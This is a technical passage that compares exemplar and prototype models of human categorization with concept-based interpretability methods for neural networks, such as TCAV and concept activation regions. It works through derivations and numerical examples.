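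The models also differ in how they turn sums into choices, and this difference matters even when all their weights are equal. With the logistic function, $\text{logistic}(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the two rules for a choice between A and B are

$$P_{\text{GCM}}(A \mid x) = \text{logistic}\big(\gamma\,[\log f_A(x) - \log f_B(x)]\big)$$
$$P_{\text{ALCOVE}}(A \mid x) = \text{logistic}\big(f_A(x) - f_B(x)\big)$$

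The GCM line is the choice rule with its numerator and denominator divided by $f_A^\gamma$. The ALCOVE line is *kernel logistic regression*, a standard machine-learning method. Both models give A and B equal probability exactly when the two sums are equal. Elsewhere their predictions can differ sharply, because the GCM depends on the ratio of the sums and ALCOVE on their difference.

Suppose there is one A item at 1 and one B item at 3, with $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$. The table gives the probability of an A response as a new item moves away from both.

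| New item | GCM, exponential | GCM, Gaussian | ALCOVE, exponential | ALCOVE, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At −10, the item has almost no similarity to anything in memory. ALCOVE responds almost at chance because its choice depends on the difference between the categories' totals, which are both close to zero. The GCM uses the ratio of the totals, which can still be large. With an exponential kernel, this ratio stays constant beyond the last exemplar. With a Gaussian kernel, it grows without limit, so the GCM becomes more confident as the item moves farther from the exemplars.

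Whether the GCM should confidently classify items far from its stored examples depends on what people do. Animal researchers often treat confident responses to items far out on one side of a boundary as the mark of real categorization rather than mere discrimination between the trained items. If someone has learned that A circles are small and B circles are large, a minuscule circle should be easy to classify. Without storing a boundary or a rule, the GCM classifies it confidently, while ALCOVE with fixed attention does not. But a person who knows only cats and dogs might reasonably hesitate over a jellyfish. The background-noise constant that Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley used in 1992 makes the GCM's classifications of such items similarly uncertain.

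A local kernel therefore doesn't guarantee local judgments. In both models, each exemplar's similarity approaches zero with distance, but the GCM's choice rule divides by the total similarity, so its output doesn't reflect how small that total was.

### Summed similarity as an estimate of density

The same sum also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose each category produces its members at random from some probability distribution. An ideal learner who knew both distributions would assign a new item to the category more likely to have produced it. A learner who has only a sample can estimate each distribution by placing a small bump of probability on each observed member and adding the bumps together, as the Parzen window classifier does. This is called a *kernel density estimate*, and summed similarity is one once it is rescaled so that its total area is 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the GCM's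 choice rule then gives the estimated probability that the item belongs to A, using each category's share of the stored items as its base rate.

Exemplar memory can be seen as a sound statistical procedure rather than a failure to abstract. A prototype learner assumes that a category has a simple shape and learns quickly if it does. An exemplar learner assumes much less, so it can eventually learn very irregular categories, but it needs more examples and is easier to mislead.

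The GCM's classifications depend on the width of the kernel, which narrows as $c$ increases. Suppose category A has members at 1, 2, 3 and a stray at 6, while category B has members at 5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7. A new item at 6.1 lies among the B items but right beside the stray. With an exponential kernel and $c = 10$, the GCM puts it in A with a probability of 0.95, because it almost copies the label of the nearest stored example. With $c = 1$, the probability drops to 0.33. With $c = 0.01$, it is 0.49, because the distant A items count almost as much as the near B items. In machine learning, copying the accidents of a sample is called *overfitting*. Engineers usually choose the kernel width by *cross-validation*, in which they hide some of the labelled examples and see which width predicts the hidden labels best.

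### Why learned exemplar weights can overfit

Adjustable exemplar weights make overfitting much worse because each stored exemplar adds a free parameter. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct exemplars, some set of weights always reproduces every label, even if the labels are random. This is because the kernel is strictly positive definite, so the matrix of similarities between exemplars is invertible.

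Take two items with a similarity of 0.99 and opposite labels, so that the network should produce +1 for one and −1 for the other. The only solution is a weight of 100 on the first and −100 on the second:

$$100 \times 1 - 100 \times 0.99 = 1$$

The training errors are now zero, but the network gives absurd scores to other items. Suppose the kernel is $e^{-d^2}$ and a new item lies 0.7 from the first exemplar, on the side away from the second. Its similarities to the two exemplars are 0.61 and 0.53, and its score is about 8.6. That is more than eight times the first exemplar's score, though the item is only moderately similar to that exemplar. A similarity kernel is meant to give similar items similar scores, and the huge weights defeat that purpose.

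The standard remedy is *regularization*, which penalizes large weights. The network minimizes its squared training error plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights. With a constant of 0.01, the weights in this example shrink from 100 and −100 to about 1 and −1. The scores for the two exemplars shrink to about 0.01 and −0.01, so the network hardly separates two items that it has almost no basis for telling apart.

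ALCOVE has similar protection by accident. A low learning rate keeps any single trial from changing a weight very much, and when every stimulus is new, the network learns from errors in generalization. Neither protection helps much when an experimenter repeats the same nine cards, because the network can keep increasing its weights until it has memorized the cards.

A model can also work without storing every example. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, describe SUSTAIN, which groups items into clusters and starts a new cluster only when an unexpected event occurs, such as a wrong prediction. A simple category may need just one cluster, which works like a prototype, while an irregular category gets several.

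### The dispute over response scaling

J. David Smith and John Paul Minda, who had questioned the 5-4 evidence, also objected to $\gamma$. Navarro quotes them as writing in 2002 that "adding gamma can be tantamount to adding a prototype." They complained that the exponent makes typical items stand out more from less typical ones, as prototype theory predicts. The arithmetic supports this for items of middling difficulty. With $\gamma = 2$, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65 become 0.60 and 0.78, so the gap nearly doubles.

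Defenders of the exponent can point to a psychological process that produces it. A person who stores instances has to recall them to estimate the probability that an item belongs to A. In the random-walk model of Nosofsky and Palmeri, she retrieves exemplars one at a time, and is more likely to retrieve those that are more similar to the item. Each A exemplar raises a tally by one, and each B exemplar lowers it by one. She responds when either category leads by $\gamma$. The GCM's choice rule gives exactly the probability that she chooses A. In the earlier example with equal attention, each retrieval favours A with a probability of 0.73, and a person who waits for a lead of three chooses A 95 percent of the time.

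Navarro shows that this procedure is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that decides as fast as possible for a given error rate. If the learner starts with no idea how strongly her memories will favour either category, each retrieved exemplar multiplies the odds by three. A lead of three therefore means odds of 27 to 1, or an error tolerance of about 3.6 percent. On this interpretation, $\gamma$ measures the learner's caution and is unrelated to the contents of memory. Navarro also considers interpretations in which $\gamma$ changes category similarity, or even the set of things that memory represents, and he deliberately doesn't choose between the interpretations.

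Taking $c$ into account resolves much of the disagreement. If $c$ and the attention weights are fixed, $\gamma$ can't change which of two categories is more probable for any item, or how items rank by their probability of being classified as A. It can only make those probabilities more extreme. But researchers usually estimate $c$ and $\gamma$ together, and a low $c$ with a high $\gamma$ gives the prototype-like behaviour derived above. Smith and Minda's objection is therefore strong against a fitted model with those values and much weaker against one with a high $c$. Comparisons of the two theories need to report the estimate of $c$, as well as how well each theory fits, to show whether the objection applies.

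### When distances are not enough

A more basic challenge is that, in one case, the distances between exemplars don't predict which categories people find hard. *Exemplar models can't see the forest for the trees* compares three category structures, each with eight exemplars on a nine-by-nine grid. All three require attention to both dimensions, and they match in the distances within and between categories. They differ in organization, because only one structure has categories that can be separated by a straight line, which runs diagonally.

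People learned the structure with the diagonal boundary significantly better and generalized from it better. ALCOVE couldn't reproduce this. Its similarity kernel uses only the distances between stimuli, so it should learn structures with matched distances equally fast. Another similarity-based model, DIVA, accounted for the data well. DIVA learns to reconstruct the members of each category and assigns an item to the category whose reconstruction is closest to it, so it can learn how dimensions vary together within a category.

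This is better evidence against ALCOVE than a slightly worse fit would be, because the design removes what the model depends on. It doesn't support prototypes in general, though, because Levering, Conaway and Kurtz found that people learned linearly inseparable categories more easily than separable ones, so a straight boundary doesn't always help. With enough practice, people can also learn categories with very irregular boundaries. In a 1995 experiment by McKinley and Nosofsky, five participants learned two such categories of circles with radial lines, and an exemplar model fitted their responses better than competing models did. The matched-distance result suggests that people are sensitive to some regularity across exemplars that a sum of separate similarities leaves out.

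### Rocks

All these experiments used artificial shapes, whose dimensions the experimenter chose. For natural objects, researchers first have to find the dimensions. One way is *multidimensional scaling*, in which people rate how similar pairs of objects are, and an algorithm arranges the objects in a space so that similar ones lie close together.

Nosofsky and several co-workers did this with photographs of rocks in a series of studies from 2017 onward. As Bennett and Gobet recount, the similarity ratings yielded a space of eight dimensions. In another version, people rated the rocks on 17 dimensions taken from geology textbooks. Some were continuous, such as lightness, shininess and roughness, and others were yes-or-no, such as whether a rock has stripes or holes. An exemplar model using these spaces accounted well for how people classified the rocks, so exemplar theory isn't confined to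 artificial categories. In 2020 Sanders and Nosofsky trained a deep network to predict a rock's coordinates from its picture, which lets the model handle rocks that nobody has rated.

Bennett and Gobet, who propose a rival model, object that the procedure takes human knowledge as its input. They argue that a model whose space comes from people's similarity ratings doesn't explain how people came to see those similarities, and that even a perfect model of rocks couldn't be applied to cats until someone had collected ratings of cats. Both points are correct and limit how much the GCM explains, but they don't make its success trivial. A similarity rating of two rocks doesn't include either rock's category, so predicting classifications from such ratings can still fail, as the mapping hypothesis did. The objection applies more strongly to the network, because Sanders and Nosofsky trained it on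 human ratings as well.

### Ten thousand photographs

Ratings also become impractical for large collections, since ten thousand photographs form almost 50 million pairs. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2021), in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, give this rapid growth in pairs as one of two main limitations of multidimensional scaling. The other is that it cannot place a new item without new ratings. A network trained to recognize images avoids both problems because it turns any picture into an activation vector, which the psychological model can use as the picture's position in its space.

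The same three researchers had already tested this approach on a large scale in *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020). They collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, deer, ship and truck. Each photograph received about 50 judgments, enough to estimate how people split on ambiguous images. The researchers compared prototype and exemplar models in five spaces. Two came from networks trained to classify images, AlexNet and the more accurate DenseNet. The others were the raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, and the features of a network trained without category labels.

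The prototype models compared each new picture with the average of a category's 1,000 pictures, while the exemplar models compared it with all 1,000. Both used a Gaussian kernel and a response-scaling exponent. The choice of space made much more difference than the choice of model, and the two networks trained to classify gave by far the best predictions. In every space, prototype models that could reweight the dimensions did about as well as the exemplar model. The best prototype model was 2 percent ahead in how often it correctly predicted people's second most common answer.

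Simulations by Battleday and colleagues suggest why the laboratory results didn't carry over. The simulations used artificial categories that varied in complexity, number of dimensions and number of training items. For complex categories with few dimensions, exemplar models outperformed prototype models as the number of training items grew. Most of the experiments that favoured exemplar models were run under these conditions. With many dimensions and many training items, both kinds of model did equally well. A flat boundary in a space with hundreds of dimensions can separate categories that no straight line could separate in a plane, so the prototype model's main weakness matters much less.

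These results may not mean that people store prototypes of cats and trucks. The researchers point out that AlexNet and DenseNet learned their features to separate these categories with flat boundaries, which gives prototype models an advantage. They note that prototype models also matched exemplar models on pixels and edges, which nobody optimized for this purpose. But that tie is weak evidence about either kind of model, because both predicted people's choices poorly in those spaces.

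The comparison was also uneven. The most flexible prototype model had a separate set of dimension weights for each of the ten categories, while the exemplar model had one set for all of them, because a more flexible version would have required too much computation. The 1,000 pictures per category also only approximated the participants' memories, since people learn what a cat is from the other cats they have seen throughout their lives.

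A tie also can't distinguish the theories when one model can imitate the other. The exemplar model in this comparison had a free distance scale and a free exponent, so it could approximate a prototype model with shared dimension weights by combining a low sensitivity with a high exponent. Bennett and Gobet cite the study as showing that the superiority of exemplar theory doesn't extend to natural images. That is a fair reading, but the study doesn't show that prototype theory is superior.

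### Whether a network's space is a psychological space

Applying the GCM to activation vectors assumes that distances between the vectors behave like psychological distances. Carstensen, Favila and Frankland (2025) tested this in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization*, using 24 vision models and six sets of 120 images, including animals, fruits and furniture. For every pair of images within a set, they compared people's similarity ratings with the distance between the images' activation vectors in each model's last hidden layer.

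Rated similarity fell steeply at short distances and then levelled off, as Shepard's law predicts. A Gaussian curve accounted for 85 percent of the variance, an exponential curve for 82 percent and a straight line for 68 percent. Distances in the networks also accounted for about 87 percent of the variance in distances derived from the human ratings by multidimensional scaling, compared with 8 percent for distances between raw pixels. The researchers averaged the pairs in groups before computing these figures, so a network's distance predicts the rating of an individual pair less well.

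Carstensen and colleagues found that the networks systematically overestimated the distances between images that people considered very similar, such as two different pictures of giraffes. This happened in all the models and image sets. The error matters for testing exemplar theory because, when $c$ is high, a few close neighbours supply most of the summed similarity, so the exemplar model depends on short distances much more than a prototype model, which uses the distance to an average. Battleday and colleagues let their best models reweight the dimensions, which may have corrected part of the error. Even so, some of the exemplar model's lost advantage in photographs could come from the networks' similarity space rather than from how people categorize.

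## Concept activation vectors: an example set turned into a direction

The best-known way of defining a concept by examples in explainable AI is to use the examples to find a direction in a network's activation space, called a *concept activation vector* (CAV). The examples are needed only once, to find the direction, whereas exemplar models in psychology use their exemplars every time they categorize a new item. If "striped" corresponds to a direction, an analyst can check whether the network's score for "zebra" rises when a picture's activation vector moves in that direction.

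### From pictures to a score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced *Testing with CAVs* (TCAV). The analyst collects an example set and random comparison examples, records their activation vectors in one layer, and fits a *linear classifier*, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ for a point $x$ and assigns the point to the concept if the result is positive. The weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the concept's side. The CAV, $v$, is $w$ scaled to length 1. The analyst discards $b$, which only sets the boundary's position.

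The next step uses photographs of zebras. Let $f(x)$ be the activation vector of photograph $x$, and let $h$ be the function by which the rest of the network turns an activation vector into a score for "zebra". The *directional derivative* is the rate at which this score changes as the activation vector moves along the CAV:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast the score changes with each unit's activation. In a layer with two units, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) give $S = 0.30 - 0.16 = 0.14$, so a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score.

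The *TCAV score* is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. If $S is positive for 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8. A tiny positive derivative counts as much as a large one. In the last hidden layer of a typical classifier, the class score is a linear function of the activations, so every photograph has the same gradient and therefore the same $S$. The TCAV score for a single CAV in that layer is therefore either 0 or 1.

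Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random. To filter out meaningless ones, TCAV repeats the fit, typically 500 times, with different batches of comparison examples, and uses a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. This is the score assumed for a random direction, which should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. In one layer, the test removed a "dotted" CAV that had a high score for zebras. Because the concept examples stay the same in every fit, passing the test doesn't show that another 50 striped pictures would give a similar result.

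The comparison examples can also come from related concepts, which produces a *relative CAV*. For example, an analyst can contrast striped textures with dotted and meshed ones, so that the direction reflects what distinguishes stripes from the other textures.

### The caption experiment

In 2018 the inventors of TCAV tested it on networks for which they could roughly work out the right answer. They wrote captions in pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different amounts of caption noise. At a noise level of 0.3, each caption had a 30 percent chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct class name. A network could learn to recognize a cab from the picture, from the word "cab", or from both. To find out which, the researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions, where accuracy stays high only if a network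 uses the picture.

They made one set of CAVs from the pictures and another from the captions, shuffling all the other pixels each time. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores showed the same pattern. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.

The researchers also showed 50 people *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. The participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. With the maps, they answered correctly 52 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They were about as likely to be very confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

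The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can recover a known fact about a network. It is weaker evidence that TCAV explains networks better than saliency maps do, because participants had to interpret the maps but not the TCAV scores, which the researchers read directly.

### The weight vector is a sum of examples

The case for calling this an exemplar model rests on the weight vector. Suppose the classifier minimizes its training error plus a penalty on the length of $w$, as ridge regression, support vector machines and the usual form of penalized logistic regression all do. Any $w$ can be split into two parts, $w = u + r$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of the training pictures' activation vectors and $r$ is perpendicular to all of them. For each training picture, $r \cdot x_i = 0$, so $r$ has no effect on the training error. But it makes $w$ longer, which increases the penalty. The best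 $w$ therefore has $r = 0$:

$$w = \sum_i a_i x_i$$

This result is the *representer theorem*. The classifier's score for a new picture, apart from the constant $b$, is then

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i a_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This is the sum over examples that exemplar models use, with the dot product as its kernel.

In logistic regression, the coefficients $a_i$ have a simple meaning. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a striped picture and 0 for a comparison picture, and let $p_i$ be the classifier's probability that picture $i$ is striped. If the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

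$$a_i = \frac{y_i - p_i}{\lambda}$$

Each picture counts in proportion to the classifier's error on it. If the classifier gives one striped picture a 0.6 probability of being striped and another 0.95, the first counts eight times as much. Comparison pictures get negative coefficients. ALCOVE, a psychological model, also learns its exemplar weights from errors, so the two methods are similar in how they learn as well as in their formulas.

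The theorem doesn't hold for every linear classifier. Lasso regression penalizes the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length of $w$. Suppose the only striped example is at (2, 1) and the only comparison example is at the origin. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate gives (2, 1) a particular score with the smallest penalty, so $w$ points along (1, 0), which is not a multiple of (2, 1).

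### Why the examples can be thrown away

The sum of dot products with the examples reduces to a dot product with a single vector, $w$, so the analyst can delete the pictures after computing $w$. Related methods that use a Gaussian kernel still need examples.

TCAV is even further from an exemplar model than the classifier is, because it never compares a zebra photograph with the striped examples. Up to the scaling of $w$, the directional derivative is

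$$S(x) \propto \sum_i a_i\,\big(\nabla h(f(x)) \cdot x_i\big)$$

Each example contributes to $S$ according to how well its activation vector lines up with the gradient. The photograph affects $S$ only through that gradient, so two zebra photographs with the same gradient get the same $S$, even if one closely resembles an example and the other resembles none.

If all the striped examples have the same coefficient, only their mean affects the vector. Suppose one user supplies the points (1.5, 0) and (2.5, 0), and another supplies (2, 3) and (2, −3). Both sets have the mean (2, 0). The table compares a point's dot product with this mean to the sum of $e^{-d^2}$ over the examples, where $d$ is the point's distance from each example.

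| New point | Dot product with the mean, either set | Gaussian sum, first set | Gaussian sum, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 4 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 1.56 | 0.0002 |

The point (2, 3) is one of the second user's examples, but the dot product gives it the same score as (2, 0), where she has no examples. If the second coordinate measured whether stripes were horizontal or vertical, her vector would not show that all her examples had strongly horizontal or strongly vertical stripes.

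### Owen's theorem

Logistic regression gives its examples unequal coefficients, so swapping one set for another with the same mean will usually change the vector. In *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Owen (2007) proved that this difference disappears as the number of comparison examples grows without bound. This limit is natural to study for CAVs because random pictures are available in almost unlimited numbers, while a concept in the widely used Broden dataset has about 50 examples on average, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes.

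Suppose there are $n$ fixed concept examples with mean $\bar{x}$, and $N$ comparison examples from a distribution $F_0$. Logistic regression without a penalty estimates an intercept and a slope vector $\beta$, which plays the role of $w$. As $N$ grows, the intercept falls toward minus infinity, roughly like $-\log N$. Under two conditions, the slope approaches the solution of

$$\frac{\int x\,e^{\beta \cdot x}\,dF_0(x)}{\int e^{\beta \cdot x}\,dF_0(x)} = \bar{x}$$

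The left side is a weighted average of the comparison distribution that gives more weight to points farther along $\beta$. The limiting slope makes this average equal to the mean of the concept examples, which is the only property of the examples that appears in the equation.

This happens because each picture's coefficient is the classifier's error on it. With 50 striped pictures and a million random ones, the classifier gives almost every picture, including the striped ones, a probability near zero of being striped, so its error on each striped picture is close to 1. All 50 therefore count almost equally and affect the direction almost entirely through their mean.

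If the comparison distribution is normal with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, the limit is

$$\beta = \Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar{x} - \mu_0)$$

Owen illustrated the theorem and its two conditions with one-dimensional calculations. The table gives the estimated slope in three cases.

| Comparison examples | Normal distribution, one concept example at 1 | Cauchy distribution, one concept example at 1 | Uniform from 0 to 1, concept examples at 0.5 and 2 |
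|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.575 | 0.12223 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 1.071 | 0.00975 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.011 | 0.00095 | 5.82 |
| 10,000 | 1.002 | 0.00010 | 7.62 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.00001 | 9.54 |

With normal comparison data, the slope settles at 1, the value given by the formula. The Cauchy distribution violates the condition that extreme values must be rare enough for the integrals to be finite, and the slope shrinks to zero. The comparison distribution must also *surround* the concept mean, with some of it lying beyond the mean in every direction. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 fails this condition because the concept mean is 1.25. No reweighting of numbers between 0 and 1 can produce that average, so the slope keeps growing.

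The second condition can easily fail in a neural network. In many layers, including AlexNet's hidden layers, activations are never negative. Suppose one unit's activation is zero for all 50 striped pictures but not for all the random ones. The concept mean on that unit is then zero, and no random picture falls below it, so making the unit's weight more negative always improves the fit. Owen describes a similar problem with a yes-or-no variable that is never "yes" among the rare cases.

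### Finite samples and penalties

Owen also checked the theorem on a real dataset of 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active. He replaced all 608 with a single point at their mean and fitted the logistic regression again. Apart from the intercept, the coefficients hardly changed, and the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.9999. The theorem describes the limit of infinite imbalance, but almost 50 inactive compounds for each active one was evidently enough for it to hold approximately.

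But the compounds had only six variables, whereas a network layer can have thousands. With 4,096 weights, a linear classifier can perfectly separate 50 striped pictures from about 4,000 random ones unless the points are arranged in an unusual way. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution, because larger weights always improve the fit.

The number of comparison examples needed also grows quickly with the distance between the two groups. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) derives the size of the random error around Owen's limit. To leading order, this error also depends on the concept examples only through their mean. For a single normal variable with a standard deviation of 1, the paper's variance formula implies that a standard error of 0.1 requires about 540 comparison examples if the concept mean is one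 standard deviation from the comparison mean, about 27,000 at two standard deviations, and about 8 million at three.

In a wide layer, the distance is likely to be much larger than three standard deviations. If 4,096 activations followed a normal distribution, even the average of 50 random pictures would typically be about $\sqrt{4096/50} \approx 9$ standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations on thousands of units add up. Unpenalized logistic regression therefore cannot reach Owen's limit in such a layer, even though random pictures are easy to collect.

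The theorem is more relevant to CAVs when the fit is penalized. Li, Bellotti and Adams (2019), in *Issues Using Logistic Regression with Class Imbalance*, extended Owen's result to weighted and penalized fits and showed that the rare examples can again be replaced by their mean. They warned that this causes problems when the rare class has structure that its mean doesn't capture, and suggested dividing the class into clusters. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, pointed out that the penalized slope in that analysis shrinks to zero as the imbalance grows.

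A slope of zero is useless for classification, but a CAV needs only a direction. Suppose the classifier minimizes its average error per picture plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\beta\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero and letting $N$ grow gives

$$\beta \approx \frac{n}{\lambda(n+N)}\,(\bar{x} - \mu_0)$$

The length goes to zero, but the direction approaches that of the difference between the two means. With an absolute-value penalty like lasso's, enough comparison examples make every weight exactly zero, which leaves no direction.

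A strong squared penalty has the same effect even with few comparison examples. It keeps the weights so small that the classifier gives every picture nearly the same probability. All the striped pictures then have nearly the same error, and the direction is again close to the difference of means. In practice, whether a logistic-regression CAV uses anything besides the mean may therefore depend more on the strength of the penalty than on the number of comparison examples.

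### Classifiers that use more than the mean

Owen's theorem covers logistic regression, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* describes as TCAV's default. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes linear support vector machines as the most common choice for CAVs. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. Examples well beyond the margin have a coefficient of zero, so the direction depends on the examples nearest the boundary.

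The two example sets from the table show the difference when each is paired with a single comparison example at (0, 1). A support vector machine that must separate the groups without errors gives a direction from the comparison example to the nearest point on the line segment between the two concept examples. This point is (1.5, 0) for the first set and (2, 1) for the second, so the directions are (1.5, −1) and (2, 0). The difference of means is (2, −1) for both sets. If a photograph has the gradient (1, 1.8), its directional derivative along the machine's direction is negative with the first set and positive with the second. A support vector machine can therefore fail the mean-replacement test in a way that changes the TCAV score, although it stores no examples once it has the vector.

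Some other classifiers use more than the mean even with infinitely many comparison examples. Glasserman and Li proved that a broad class of loss functions has the same limit as logistic regression, but that exponential losses, such as AdaBoost's, do not. With AdaBoost's loss, each concept example has a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta \cdot x_i/2}$ in the limit, so the examples least far along the direction count most.

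For instance, suppose the comparison examples have a standard normal distribution centred on the origin. For the concept examples (1.5, 0) and (2.5, 0), the limiting slope under AdaBoost's loss is (3.32, 0). For (1, 1) and (3, −1), which have the same mean, it is (2.74, 1.26), about 25 degrees away from the first slope. With logistic regression, the slope approaches (2, 0) in both cases.

### Detecting a concept and finding its direction

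Owen's formula for normal data multiplies the difference of means by $\Sigma_0^{-1}$, which can change its direction. The limiting logistic-regression slope can therefore point in a different direction from the difference of means, even though it uses only the mean of the concept examples. Suppose striped pictures activate the first of two units by 1 more than random pictures do, on average, and activate the second equally. Each unit has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5 because both also respond to brightness. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the limiting slope is (1.33, −0.67).

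The classifier puts a negative weight on the second unit because this cancels some of the variation that brightness causes in the first, which helps it detect stripes. But TCAV uses the vector to represent how the activations change when a picture becomes more striped, and in this example only the first unit changes. If the zebra score has the gradient (1, 3), adding stripes raises the score, but its derivative along the classifier's vector is negative.

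Pahde and colleagues call the classifier's weight vector a *filter* and propose using a *pattern* instead. A filter predicts the concept label from the activations. A pattern does the reverse and predicts each unit's activation from the label:

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\text{cov}[a, t]}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, $t$ is the label and $\sigma_t^2$ is the label's variance. With labels of 0 and 1, the best prediction for each group is its mean activation, so the pattern is the mean activation of the concept examples minus that of the comparison examples. This is a weighted sum of examples, with equal weights within each group. Replacing either set with another that has the same mean activation leaves the pattern unchanged.

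To compare the two kinds of vector, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the beak. They treated the difference between a picture's activations with and without the concept as the true concept direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image-recognition network, the pattern vectors were closer to this direction than the vectors from support vector machines. The support vector machine vectors were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

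The first of these results follows partly from the definitions, because the average of many with-and-without differences is itself a difference of means. The TCAV results for the birds are more informative. Each class had only one valid feature, so scores should have been far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifiers' vectors gave scores closer to it. For a third network, ResNet18, every method got a perfect result.

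The researchers also used the vectors to make networks stop relying on the timestamps. In VGG16, the share of the explanations' relevance that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62 percent to 26 percent with the pattern vector and to 55 percent with the support vector machine's vector. In ResNet18, it dropped from 30 percent to 28 and 29 percent with the two vectors. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier vectors for detecting whether a concept is present, which fits the brightness example.

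### Means in current use

Several recent methods find the direction without training a classifier. *FastCAV* (2025) computes the vector that runs from the mean of all the pictures, striped and random, to the mean of the striped ones. This vector is $N/(n+N)$ times the difference between the two groups' means, so it has the same direction. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026) treats the pattern vector and the difference of means as one method. The variance of this method falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the sample grows, as it does for logistic-regression CAVs.

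The 2023 survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* describes a variant that averages only the concept examples, so the choice of comparison examples can't affect the vector. But the average then includes whatever all pictures have in common. If the activations for random pictures average (10, 10) and those for striped pictures average (12, 10), the striped average points about 40 degrees away from the difference between the two averages, (2, 0).

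In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) use a difference of means in a system that finds concepts automatically and marks where they appear in a picture. They chose it because earlier work had found it more robust than classifier-based vectors. To keep backgrounds out of the average, they cut out the relevant region of each picture, such as a bird's yellow beak, and use regions that show other concepts as comparison examples. Cleaner examples can give a more accurate mean, but if yellow beaks come in two very different shapes, the vector still represents only their average.

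## Concept activation regions: an example set kept as a kernel classifier

A single direction can represent a concept well only if the activations change in roughly the same way wherever the concept appears. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) dropped this assumption in *Concept Activation Regions*. They represent a concept by a *concept activation region* (CAR), the part of activation space that a kernel classifier assigns to the concept. The classifier compares each new activation vector with stored examples, so it is much closer to the psychological exemplar models than a CAV is.

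### Stripes on tigers and zebras

The main example is a network that sorts photographs into tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The last step of such a network usually computes each class score as a linear function of the last hidden layer, so training favours activations that flat boundaries can separate by animal. Because the network never receives labels for stripes, training doesn't favour a flat boundary between striped and plain animals.

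Suppose the layer has two units and the animals form tight clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), lions at (1, −1), cows at (−1, 1) and zebras at (−1, −1). The class scores $x+y$, $x-y$, $-x+y$ and $-x-y$, in the same order, identify every animal correctly. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the lions and cows. The striped and plain animals also have the same mean, (0, 0), so the difference of means gives no direction.

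A real network may not produce this arrangement, and the problem is less likely in wide layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite Cover's theorem, which counts the ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points. In a layer with five units, a flat boundary can separate ten clusters into two groups in 764 of the 1,024 possible ways. With nine or more units, it can separate them in all 1,024 ways, unless the clusters are specially aligned. Regions should therefore have the greatest advantage in narrow layers with many clusters.

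The method assumes *concept smoothness* instead of a flat boundary. Where activation vectors are dense, two points close together should either both have the concept or both lack it. Tigers and zebras can then form separate clusters within one concept.

### From a density to a region

The user supplies equal numbers of examples with and without the concept. TCAV's random comparison examples may include stripes by chance, but here every comparison example should lack them. If $p_n$ and $q_n$ are the activation vectors of the striped and comparison examples, the *concept density* at a point $h$ is

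$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} k(h, p_n) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} k(h, q_n)$$

With the kernel $e^{-d^2}$ and one example per animal, the density is 0.48 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.48 at the lion and cow corners. It is zero at the centre and approaches zero far away. If the kernel were a dot product, the density would be zero everywhere, because the two means are equal.

The region could simply be the set of points with positive density, but every judgment would then require all the examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead fit a *support vector classifier*, which usually needs fewer:

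$$s(h) = \sum_n \alpha_n\,k(h, p_n) - \sum_n \alpha'_n\,k(h, q_n) + \beta$$

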